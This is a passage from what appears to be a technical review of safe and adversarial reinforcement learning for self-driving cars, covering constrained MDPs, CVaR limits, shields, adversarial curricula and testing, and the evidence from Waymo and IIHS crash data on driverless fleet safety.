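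This rule depends on removing unsolvable attacks. A crash that no driver could avoid has a p of zero, so it gets the highest weight. Without the filter, the curriculum would concentrate on the attacks from which the policy learns least. Mei and colleagues did not test the curriculum with CAT's unfiltered attacks, so the size of this effect is unknown.

To avoid running every situation, a predictor estimates p from how the driver would act in 149 fixed test situations, together with the driver's planned actions and value estimates in the situation concerned. The prediction is right 73 per cent of the time. In the tenth of cases where it is most confident of failure, the driver fails 88.5 per cent of the time.

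Two simpler curricula used the same avoidable attacks but brought little benefit. One ranked situations by a fixed measure of difficulty, and the other used the driver's past results. In normal traffic, their crash rates were 14.7 and 14.9 per cent, compared with 14.8 per cent for random selection and 11.8 per cent for AlignADV. Under attack, both did worse than random selection. The value of a curriculum here seems to depend on an up-to-date estimate of what the driver can do.

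AlignADV also learns faster than CAT, although the reported saving of 40.6 per cent of training steps depends on the target. Mei and colleagues counted the steps until the crash rate in normal traffic fell below 16 per cent. AlignADV needed about 564,000 steps and CAT about 950,000. CAT's final crash rate was 15.95 per cent, so it reached the target only near the end of training. With 75 per cent route completion as the target, the saving is 32.1 per cent.

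Mixing normal traffic into training should keep a driver from expecting an attack at every junction. AlignADV starts with unaltered recordings and gradually raises the chance of a new attack, which reaches 90 per cent halfway through training. The driver still improved in normal traffic, so training mostly on attacks need not make ordinary driving worse. Mei and colleagues did not vary the proportion of attacks, so their results do not show which mixture is best.

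Difficulty may be the wrong thing to measure. In *Lamarck's Driving School*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that training on realistic, difficult or risky situations does not necessarily improve the driver. They train a copy of the driver on each of several mixtures of situations, keep the copies that perform best, and start the next round from what those copies have learned. The type of challenge in the winning mixtures changed from stage to stage.

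Ye and colleagues report that the full search reduced performance loss by up to 25 per cent compared with their baseline, and that a fixed schedule distilled from it reduced the loss by 19 per cent. Performance loss combines several aspects of driving, so these figures are not reductions in crashes. The full search also takes a lot of computation, because evaluating a mixture requires training a driver on it.

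### Estimating risk without an adversary

Some recent methods with game theory in their names do not train an adversary. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents one called GTR2L, in which no vehicle is rewarded for making the car crash. An ensemble of networks predicts the next state of the traffic and the chance of a collision or a traffic violation. The method uses game theory to account for other drivers in these predictions. A basic prediction ignores how they respond to one another, and each further level takes the previous level's prediction as an input.

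GTR2L measures the risk of an action as:

f = 0.9 × predicted cost + 0.1 × uncertainty

Both quantities lie between 0 and 1, and the driver must keep the average f at or below 0.5. With these weights, uncertainty has a limited direct effect. The limit is reached at a predicted cost of 0.56 when the networks are completely certain and 0.44 when they are as uncertain as possible, so uncertainty alone can never reach it. Uncertainty also acts indirectly, by shortening the period over which the driver plans and widening the safety margin around other vehicles.

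The most demanding test in ordinary traffic was a long route with junctions, a roundabout, traffic lights and a stretch of highway. The driving score weights the success rate at 0.8 and speed, as a share of the maximum, at 0.2. The values in the last column of the table were calculated backwards from that formula and are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

| Driver | Success | Collisions | Driving score | Speed, share of maximum |
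|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car-following rules | 46% | 32% | 0.45 | about 40% |
| SAC | 72% | 24% | 0.70 | about 60% |
| SAC with a safety constraint | 81% | 17% | 0.76 | about 55% |
| FNI-RL, an earlier predictive method | 88% | 12% | 0.81 | about 55% |
| GTR2L | 95% | 5% | 0.90 | about 70% |

GTR2L had the fewest collisions and apparently the highest speed, so its safety did not come from driving slowly. Its advantage was smaller in heavy traffic on a road with two sets of traffic lights, where GTR2L and the car-following rules both collided in 3 per cent of episodes. The driving scores for that road do not fit the stated formula. For example, SAC's score of 0.84 would require an average speed 24 per cent above the maximum.

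Hu and colleagues also tested emergencies on a simulated highway, where the car in front might stop suddenly or a neighbouring car might cut in. GTR2L succeeded significantly more often than ten human drivers using a steering wheel and pedals in the same simulator. The simulator triggered the emergencies at random, and GTR2L had trained with them. In this respect, the test resembles the random interference on the race track more than a contest with an adversary.

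On the long route, the complete GTR2L method collided in 6 per cent of the final training episodes. Removing its predictions of how other drivers respond raised the collision rate by 5 percentage points, and removing its adjustable safety margin raised it by 3.5. Every version tested kept the risk constraint, and none set the weight of uncertainty to zero, so the effect of penalising uncertainty is unknown.

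It is also unclear which kind of uncertainty GTR2L penalises. One formula combines the spread that each network predicts (aleatoric) with the disagreement between networks (epistemic), but the formula for planning several steps ahead averages only the predicted spreads. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, use the same average in SAGE, a method that hands control to an expert when predicted danger and uncertainty are too high. They describe the average as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, but it would also be high for ten networks that agreed exactly and each predicted a wide spread.

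Among the methods that train against an adversary, IGCARL comes closest to modelling risk explicitly, because it limits predicted collisions. That limit applies to an average and does not account for variance. AlignADV predicts failures only to decide what the driver should practise, and the driver maximises its average return. None of these studies trains the same driver with and without an adversary, and with and without a risk term. The race-track experiment is still the closest to such a test.

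## Constraints, shields and other methods of safe reinforcement learning

A designer who penalises variance or trains against an adversary cannot say in advance how often the driver will crash. Many other safe reinforcement learning methods set a limit first, such as one collision in a thousand crossings, and try to keep the driver within it.

### Where the risk term and the adversary belong

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divided the field into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores. In their risk-sensitive group, the agent maximises its average return minus a multiple β of some measure of risk ω (omega):

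E[G] − βω

The measure can be the return variance or the probability of ending in an error state. In their worst-case group, the agent maximises its average return under the most harmful model p in a set of possible models:

max over policies of min over p of E[G | p]

RARARL uses both ideas. The protagonist's score has the risk-sensitive form, with ensemble variance as ω. The adversary replaces the minimum over models, but it chooses driving actions.

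The survey repeats an example by Heger in which one policy has an average return of 311 + 2γ but can return as little as 44 + 2γ, while another always returns 310 + 2γ. An agent that maximises the average return chooses the first policy for one extra point, while a worst-case agent chooses the second. Heger's worst-case learning rule, however, lowers an estimate after a worse outcome and never raises it again. When Gaskett tried the rule on a grid with a cliff, its extreme pessimism could do more harm than good.

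Methods that change exploration use outside knowledge, such as demonstrations or a teacher's advice, or let a measure of risk influence which actions the agent tries. RARARL's risk term arguably belongs in this group too, since it apparently affects only which actions the driver tries during training.

García and Fernández also described a constrained group of methods, in which the agent maximises its average return subject to limits. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, call this the most common approach of recent years and treat robust methods as a separate but related field. They sort constraints by what the designer limits: expected total cost, the cost at every step, the probability of failure, or a risk measure such as CVaR or variance. A designer can also write a constraint as a rule in temporal logic. In the survey's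 driving examples, collision avoidance is a constraint on every step, while a limit on variance prevents erratic acceleration and so keeps the ride comfortable.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven kinds of constraint. It leaves the variance limit out of its framework and describes it as particularly useful in finance. Other surveys divide the field by technique. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), for example, covers two tools that control engineers use to prove that a system stays within a safe region.

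### A limit on expected cost

Suppose a car reaches a crossing where a building hides the side road. It can cross at full speed for a reward of 10 or creep forward for a reward of 4. At full speed it hits a vehicle from the side road in 1 per cent of crossings, and it never does when creeping.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the danger out of the reward. Each step has a reward r and a separate cost c, and the agent has to solve:

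maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

If a collision costs 1, everything else costs 0 and nothing is discounted, the expected cost is the probability of a collision. When d is 0.001, the best policy crosses at full speed one time in ten and creeps otherwise, which gives an average reward of 4.6.

The usual way to find such a policy is to subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward, so that the agent maximises r − λc, and to adjust the multiplier λ during training:

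λ ← λ + κ (expected cost − d)

Here κ (kappa) sets the size of the adjustment, and λ never drops below zero. The multiplier λ is the penalty for a collision, and it rises while the driver's crash rate is above the limit and falls while it is below. At the crossing it settles around 600, where both options are equally good, since 10 − 0.01 × 600 = 4. A designer who sets the crash penalty by hand has to find this number by trial and error, whereas in a CMDP the designer chooses the acceptable crash rate and the algorithm searches for the penalty.

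The limit may hold only on average over many versions of the policy. With κ at 10,000, each update raises λ by 90 while the car drives at full speed and lowers it by 10 while the car creeps. The multiplier therefore keeps crossing 600, and the car drives at full speed after about one update in ten. The average crash rate is 0.1 per cent, as required, but each version of the policy has a crash rate of either 1 per cent or zero. If training stops when the current version drives at full speed, the designer gets a policy with ten times the permitted crash rate.

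CMDPs are mathematically easier to solve than the corresponding problems for return variance. Kushwaha and colleagues show that the expected reward and the expected cost are both weighted sums of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Linear programming can therefore find the best policy efficiently if the model is known and small. Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that the corresponding problem for return variance is NP-hard.

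Adding a safety constraint to the standard algorithm SAC cut collisions from 24 to 17 per cent on Hu and colleagues' long simulated route. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, however, a constraint gave SAC little or no protection against falsified sensor readings. A policy that learns to respect a limit in ordinary traffic may not respect it in other conditions.

### How a rare disaster can satisfy the limit

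An expected cost is an average over everything the car does, so safe situations can offset dangerous ones. Suppose one crossing in twenty has a hidden side road and the others carry no risk. A car that always drives through the risky crossings at full speed collides in 1 per cent of them, or 0.05 per cent of all crossings. It satisfies the limit of 0.1 per cent without slowing down, even though its collision rate at the risky crossings is ten times that limit.

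Discounting can also hide the danger. At the discount rate used in the first section, a collision five seconds after the decision to keep going counts as 0.077 of a collision. Driving at full speed then has an expected cost of about 0.0008 and again satisfies the constraint. Wachi and colleagues' formulation gives the cost its own discount factor, so the designer can discount it less than the reward.

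The total cost also adds up harm over time. Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) object in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* that a car has to keep a safe distance at every moment, because a collision takes only one step. Suppose the cost at each step is the number of metres by which the gap to another vehicle falls short of 2 metres. A car that stays 10 centimetres too close for 20 steps has a total cost of 2, the same as a car that touches another vehicle for one step.

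One remedy is to count unsafe steps without discounting and limit their expected number. As Wachi and colleagues explain, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state can't exceed this expected number, because every run that enters one adds at least 1 to the count. But the limit can be much stricter than intended. If a car that enters the hidden lane usually stays there for 20 steps, a limit of 0.001 on the expected count allows it to enter only once in 20,000 runs.

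Lin and colleagues instead split the controls between a regular controller, which pursues the task, and an emergency controller, which tries to keep the system in a safe set for as long as possible. The emergency controller maximises the long-run survival rate per step. A rate of 0.999, for example, gives the system a 37 per cent chance of staying in the safe set for 1,000 steps. The emergency controller also assumes that the regular controller takes the most dangerous action available. This reverses the roles in RARARL, because the cautious agent treats the regular controller as its adversary. The method does not let the designer set an acceptable level of risk.

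### Limits on the tail of the cost

A tail constraint limits the CVaR of the total cost C, again over the worst share α of runs:

maximise E[G] subject to CVaR(C) ≤ d

Suppose the cost measures the severity of injuries. One style of driving causes a cost of 1 in every tenth run, and another causes a cost of 1,000 in one run out of 10,000. Both have an expected cost of 0.1, so the limit on expected cost in a CMDP allows either both or neither. The CVaR, here the average cost over the worst 1 per cent of runs, is 1 for the first style and 10 for the second, so a CVaR limit of 5 rules out only the second. If the severe injuries happened in one run out of 100,000, the second style's CVaR would also be 1, and the limit would allow it.

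If the cost only records whether a collision occurred, a tail constraint is equivalent to a limit on the collision probability. When the collision probability p is below α, the CVaR over the worst fraction α of runs is p/α. Limiting the CVaR over the worst 5 per cent of runs to 0.02 therefore limits the collision probability to 0.001. At the hidden crossing, a tail constraint is useful only if the cost is higher for a death than for a dented bumper, or adds up over several events.

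Tail constraints can also make learning harder. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) shows this in another version of the Guarded Maze. The short route brings more reward and has a lower average cost, but a guard occasionally appears and causes a cost far above the limit. The long route has a fixed cost within the limit. An agent with an expected-cost limit took the short route. When the guard was rare enough, an earlier algorithm with a CVaR limit took neither route. The researchers believe the algorithm overestimated the cost of the long route and explored too little to correct the mistake.

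Their own algorithm, ORAC, trains several estimators of the cost and explores as if the true cost were lower than their average estimate. Suppose the estimates of the tail cost of creeping across the hidden crossing average 6, with a standard deviation of 2, and the limit is 5. An agent that uses the average avoids creeping. If ORAC subtracts one standard deviation, it gets a cost of 4, which is below the limit, so it tries creeping and learns the true cost. In the maze, ORAC found the long route. McCarthy and colleagues also report a better balance of reward and cost in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards.

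RARARL's protagonist avoids actions on which its heads disagree, so it could get stuck in the same way as the earlier algorithm. But optimism also draws an agent towards actions that really are dangerous, so ORAC's exploration suits a simulator better than a road.

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, apply CVaR to the rewards of single steps instead of whole runs. Their method replaces each reward r with:

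t − max(t − r, 0)/β

Here β is the share of worst steps, and the method adjusts the threshold t along with the multipliers. A designer can then train the policy with a standard algorithm such as PPO. Like single-step variance, this measure can penalise a car that stops regularly, even when all its journeys are identical.

### Shields

A shield checks each action before the car takes it and blocks it if a model predicts that it could lead to an unsafe state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) built shields from rules in temporal logic. The strictest shields allow an action only if the agent can still avoid every unsafe state, whatever happens next. The safety check that Kamran and colleagues used at simulated intersections works much the same way.

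At the hidden crossing, such a shield could require that the car can always stop before the side road. If the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second, ignoring reaction time. The shield therefore allows a speed of 10 metres per second at a distance of 10 metres. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 16.7 metres and stops well inside the crossing. This happens even though the shield applies its rule correctly, because its model overestimates the braking.

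A shield that tolerates no risk at all may stop the car from ever crossing, so some shields work with a budget. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start each run with a permitted probability of breaking the safety rule. At each step, the agent chooses an action, possibly at random, and assigns a new budget to every state that could follow. No state's budget may be lower than the risk that remains there even with the safest driving. The shield accepts the choice if:

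worst-case expected next budget ≤ current budget

The worst case covers every set of transition probabilities that the designer considers plausible. Suppose the car arrives at the crossing with a budget of 0.001. A collision needs a budget of 1, because it breaks the rule, and a safe crossing needs none. If the designer knows that full speed leads to a collision 1 per cent of the time, the shield allows full speed with a probability of at most 0.1. This is the same policy as in the CMDP, but the shield enforces it from the first run.

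The probability that a vehicle will come out of the side road is usually unknown. Suppose the car has 100 recorded crossings in which none did. A shield that uses the observed frequency of zero would always allow full speed. If the true probability is 1 per cent, the car would then collide ten times as often as the budget permits. At 95 per cent confidence, the records rule out only probabilities above about 3 per cent. A shield that assumes this worst case of 3 per cent would allow full speed about one time in thirty.

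Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield permits exactly the policies that are safe for every plausible set of probabilities. More data narrows the range of plausible probabilities, so the shield can become less restrictive. In their experiments, shields based on single estimates of the probabilities sometimes violated the safety limit, while the robust shields stayed within it and earned more reward as the data grew.

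This approach has the same structure as adversarial training, because assuming the worst case is equivalent to letting an adversary pick the probabilities. But the shield calculates this adversary's choices within limits set by the data, whereas RARARL's adversary has to learn its attacks. If it learns them badly, the protagonist seems better prepared than it is.

The guarantee covers only errors due to a small sample. If the records come from quiet mornings, the true probability may lie far outside the range when children are leaving a nearby school. The shield also needs a finite description of the situation. If that description omits cyclists on the pavement, the shield will not account for them, however much data there is about cars.

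### Safety while the agent is still learning

A CMDP learner often has to take dangerous actions to find out that they are dangerous. If each update of the multiplier in the crossing example uses 1,000 crossings, λ takes seven updates to rise from zero past 600, and the car has about 70 collisions in the meantime. In a simulator, these collisions only take up time. García and Fernández argue that an agent without any outside knowledge cannot completely avoid undesirable situations in a high-risk environment, because it would have to visit an unsafe state before it could label it as unsafe.

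*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that training starts with a rough model whose error has a known bound, and with at least one policy that is safe for every system within that bound. Its algorithm, SBSRL, samples many possible versions of the system from what it has learned so far. It accepts a new policy only if the expected cost stays within a tightened limit in all of them. At the crossing, the versions might differ in how well the car brakes, and the car would approach only at speeds acceptable in every version.

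The researchers prove that, with high probability, SBSRL satisfies the limit in every training episode, provided that it draws enough versions for one of them to be close to the truth. If a single draw is close enough with probability q, the number needed for a confidence of 95 per cent is:

M ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q)

The probability q shrinks exponentially with the number of variables that describe the state. If q is 0.1 for one variable, 29 draws are enough. For six variables, q is one in a million, and the algorithm needs about three million draws. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer draws were enough in practice. They also built a version with an ensemble of neural networks, but the proof does not cover either of these shortcuts.

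In SBSRL, one version that predicts too high a cost is enough to rule out an action, whereas under a variance penalty a majority of favourable estimates can outweigh a bad one. Suppose nine of RARARL's ten heads assign full speed a value of 10 and the tenth, which predicts trouble, assigns it 0. The mean and variance are both 9, so with a multiplier of 0.1 full speed scores 8.1 and is chosen over creeping, which scores 4.

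Even so, SBSRL limits only the expected cost. It enforces that limit both during and after training, but a policy with a small chance of disaster can still satisfy the limit in every episode, as in any other CMDP.

### What each method promises

| Method | What it limits | When the limit holds | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMDP with a multiplier | Expected cost | After training, if learning converges | A cost signal |
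| CVaR constraint | Average cost over the worst runs | After training, if learning converges and the estimated tail is accurate | A cost signal |
| Shield with a known model | Probability of an unsafe event in a run | During and after training | Exact probabilities of the relevant events |
| Robust shield | The same probability, with a stated confidence | During and after training | Earlier data and a finite description of the situation |
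| SBSRL | Expected cost in each episode, with high probability | During and after training | A prior model with bounded error and a safe starting policy |
| Variance penalty | Nothing | Never | Rewards and a multiplier |

Only a shield with a budget of zero guarantees safety at every step, and only if its model includes everything that can happen. Methods that work without a model give no guarantee of safety until training ends. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that methods based on multipliers often work well but provide no proof that the agent is safe at any given time.

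### What a variance penalty can add

Penalising variance, the last row of the table, has the fewest requirements: the designer does not have to define a cost, list the unsafe states or supply a model. This matters most for dangers that nobody listed. If a tram appears at the hidden crossing and neither the cost signal nor the shield's model includes trams, a constraint or shield offers no protection. The members of an ensemble may still disagree on which action to take, provided that they are diverse enough to react differently to an unfamiliar situation.

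The variance penalty is not tied to the crash rate, which is what matters. Limiting return variance instead of penalising it would still tie the two only weakly. If a crash lowers the return by 500 and nothing else varies, a variance limit of 250 allows about ten crashes in 10,000 runs. If ordinary delays add a variance of 100, the same limit allows only about six, so the permitted crash rate depends on how much the traffic varies. Limiting the crash probability directly avoids this problem and needs no more information, since the designer already has to identify crashes to penalise them.

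Recent methods use disagreement differently. ORAC uses it to decide what to explore, while a separate constraint limits the cost. SBSRL requires each training run to pass through enough situations where its model is uncertain, as long as the run meets the cost limit in every sampled version of the system. Both methods lead the agent towards uncertain situations, whereas RARARL trains its protagonist to avoid them.

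## What real vehicles can show about rare fatal crashes

Road crashes killed an estimated 36,640 people in the United States in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles driven, according to *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. NHTSA's early estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, as reported in Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). The 2025 rate is one death per 91 million miles, a distance that would take someone who drives 12,000 miles a year about 7,600 years to cover.

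Without interference, RARARL's driver crashed or got stuck about once in every 31 episodes, so a few hundred episodes gave a rough measure of its failure rate. Measuring the death rate of a driverless fleet takes far more driving.

### How many miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive. They treat each mile as an independent trial with a probability R of passing without a death. The chance of n miles without a death is then Rⁿ. To show with confidence C that the fleet's death rate is no higher than a benchmark, it must drive:

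n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so R, the probability of driving a mile without a death, is 0.9999999891. At 95% confidence (C = 0.95), the required distance without a death, n, is 2.996 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the lower death rate for the first half of 2026, the distance rises to about 294 million miles.

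The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim. A fleet that is safer than human drivers can also easily fail the test. A fleet with half the death rate of human driving has a 22 per cent chance of driving that far without a death, and one with a fifth of the rate has a 55 per cent chance.

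Kalra and Paddock also estimated how many miles a fleet would have to drive to show that it is better than human drivers. If its true death rate is 20 per cent lower than theirs, it needs about 5 billion miles for a 50 per cent chance of demonstrating this with 95 per cent confidence, and 11 billion for an 80 per cent chance.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the 5-billion-mile figure relies on a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This matters little for a fleet that would have about 43 deaths over 5 billion miles, but a great deal for a much safer one. If the fleet's death rate were 80 per cent below the human rate, the same formula would give 78 million miles, which cannot be right, because even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive 275 million.

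The benchmark is also open to dispute. The website Driverless Future pointed out that Kalra and Paddock count deaths, although one crash can kill several people. It gives figures of 32,166 fatal crashes and 35,091 deaths. Counting crashes would lower the benchmark by about 8 per cent and raise the minimum distance to about 300 million miles. Counting vehicles would have the opposite effect, because a crash between two cars would count twice.

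### What driverless fleets have shown about injuries

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, publishes its mileage and crash counts. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The comparison includes crashes that other road users caused.

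The table shows crashes in which anyone was injured:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |

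Across all crash types, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. That is about 183 crashes, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers over the same distance. Allowing only for chance variation in Waymo's count, the reduction could be between about 79 and 85 per cent.

The choice of benchmark adds more uncertainty than chance does. Waymo raises the human injury rate because drivers are thought not to report 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would be about 74 per cent. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo has not adjusted it for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

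A peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports the results as 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists, and 96 per cent fewer at intersections. These reductions have barely changed as the mileage has grown almost fivefold, so early luck cannot explain them.

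Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. For their preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the accounts of 736 crashes that operators of highly automated vehicles had reported to the federal government between July 2021 and December 2024. To leave out minor scrapes that human drivers seldom report, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police after each crash. They judged that 22 per cent of the crashes met or might have met this test.

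Only Waymo publishes its mileage, so crash rates can be compared only for its cars. Carrier Management (2026) reports that 64 of the police-reportable crashes involved driverless Waymo cars, which drove about 50 million miles in that period. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Teoh and colleagues therefore put the reduction at 68 per cent, though with only 64 crashes, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 60 to 76 per cent. The reduction in injury crashes was 81 per cent (ConsumerAffairs, 2026), almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

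The two comparisons differ more within individual cities. The IIHS researchers found that Waymo's crash rate was 35 per cent lower than human drivers' in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4 per cent higher in Austin, according to AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. Waymo reports injury-crash rates 90 per cent lower than human drivers' in San Francisco and 84 per cent lower in Austin. Its figures cover more miles and a different kind of crash, but the benchmark probably matters too. Teoh and colleagues used the average for each urban area, suburbs included, whereas Waymo's method gives more weight to busy districts, where human drivers crash more often.

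Despite these differences, the evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile is strong. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 161 million miles would be enough to detect a 20 per cent reduction in reported injuries. Waymo has driven further than that and reports a reduction four times as large. The result applies only to the roads its cars use. Quartz (2026) notes that these are all urban and mapped in advance by the company, and none of the five cities gets much snow.

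### Why deaths are still uncertain

Waymo's main tables count fatal and serious-injury crashes together. Its cars had 95 per cent fewer of these crashes than the benchmark, or 55 fewer, which works out at 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Because there were only three, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent, but even the lower figure is large. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that the reduction in suspected serious injuries was 85 per cent in the peer-reviewed paper.

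The number of fatal crashes in the comparison must therefore lie between zero and three, leaving aside any case where Waymo could not obtain the police report. The next table gives the highest death rate that each number would leave possible at 95 per cent confidence, if each fatal crash kills one person:

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Observed rate per 100 million miles | Highest rate still possible |
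|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 2.86 |

Even with no deaths, Waymo could only just claim a death rate no higher than the national average for 2025. After one fatal crash, whoever caused it, the data would be compatible with a rate 60 per cent above that average. The national average is also an imperfect standard because it includes rural roads, freeways and motorcycles.

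Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports for their study period and assumed that none had gone unreported, since the news media would have covered any death. But a fleet as deadly as the average human driver would have a 58 per cent chance of driving 50 million miles without a death. The study period also begins after the industry's best-known fatal crash, in which a development vehicle operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018.

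The injury data give an indirect reason to expect fewer deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. The benchmark for that distance is 58 serious crashes, so there would be about one death for every 20 serious crashes. If the same share of Waymo's serious crashes were fatal, its death rate would also be about 95 per cent lower.

The assumption that the share stays the same may not hold, because a driverless car could avoid the common mistakes that injure people and still have a rare fault that kills, such as failing to recognise an unusual obstacle at high speed. The overtaking example shows this danger, since the record looks excellent until the first head-on crash. Head-on collisions are one of the few crash types where Waymo's advantage is not statistically significant. Its cars were in 9 that set off an airbag, compared with an expected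 13, though it is not clear from the figures which driver crossed the line.

The software also changes while the miles accumulate. Miles driven by an earlier version are evidence about the current one only if the update did not introduce a new fault. Kalra and Paddock point out that verifying a change in performance itself takes many millions of miles.

### Crash records and training methods

None of these results is evidence for or against the training methods that researchers have tested in simulators, such as penalising variance or training with an adversary. Neither Waymo's comparison nor the IIHS study compares two ways of training a driver, and a fleet's crash rate depends on its sensors, maps and software, and on where and when the company lets the cars drive.

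Waymo describes how it decides that a software version is ready. Before each release, it applies its own approval guidelines and sets out the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is reasonable. This work includes comparing the software's ability to avoid collisions with that of a modelled human driver who is unimpaired and looking at the danger. That is a stricter standard than the average driver, but Waymo has no crash rate for such people because nobody records how many miles they drive. Waymo uses the crash data as a check after the release.

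### Adversaries that test a car instead of training it

Adversarial traffic can also reduce the number of test miles needed. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated traffic to create dangerous moments for a car, then corrected the results to estimate how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023).

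Most of the simulated vehicles behave as human drivers do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, one vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a probability that a neural network sets. The testers know both this probability and the natural one, so they can give each test x a weight:

W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

Here P is the probability of the test's events in natural traffic and q is their probability in the adversarial traffic. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of all tests that end in a crash, divided by the total number of tests. This technique is called importance sampling.

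For example, suppose another vehicle cuts in dangerously in one out of 10,000 tests in natural traffic, and the car crashes in a tenth of those cases. The true crash rate is then one in 100,000. If the adversary makes the vehicle cut in dangerously in half of the tests, 1,000 tests produce about 50 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, which is again one in 100,000. The testers use these weights to divide out the adversary's increase in the probability of a dangerous event. The adversary in Chow and colleagues' theorem also multiplies the probabilities of bad events, but that increase stays in the result as a measure of caution.

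Feng and colleagues train the network to make the estimate as precise as possible. The network receives a penalty only when a test ends in a crash, and the penalty is proportional to the crash's weight. The training tests come from a fixed policy, so the network cannot reduce its penalties by avoiding crashes. It can only give a higher probability to the manoeuvres that led to the crashes, which lowers the crashes' weights. When the network instead learned from tests it had generated itself, tests in the resulting traffic underestimated the crash rate.

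Learning is difficult because almost every moment of driving is harmless. The researchers therefore discard the moments when no crash is possible within a short time, such as a second, and link the remaining ones together. In one experiment, where the only aim was to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps. PPO, a standard algorithm, learned the task from the remaining steps but made no progress with the full data.

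For the physical trials, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware drove on a highway track at the American Center for Mobility and an urban track called Mcity, both real roads closed to other traffic. The surrounding vehicles existed only in a simulator, which sent their positions to the car and received the car's position in return. The car could therefore "crash" without damage. The table shows how many tests each approach needs to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent:

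| Setting | Natural traffic | Adversarial traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

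The first row has the best evidence. Feng and colleagues ran about 234 million simulated tests in natural traffic, and the weighted results from adversarial traffic matched them, both for the overall crash rate and for individual types of crash. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the adversarial traffic as in natural traffic.

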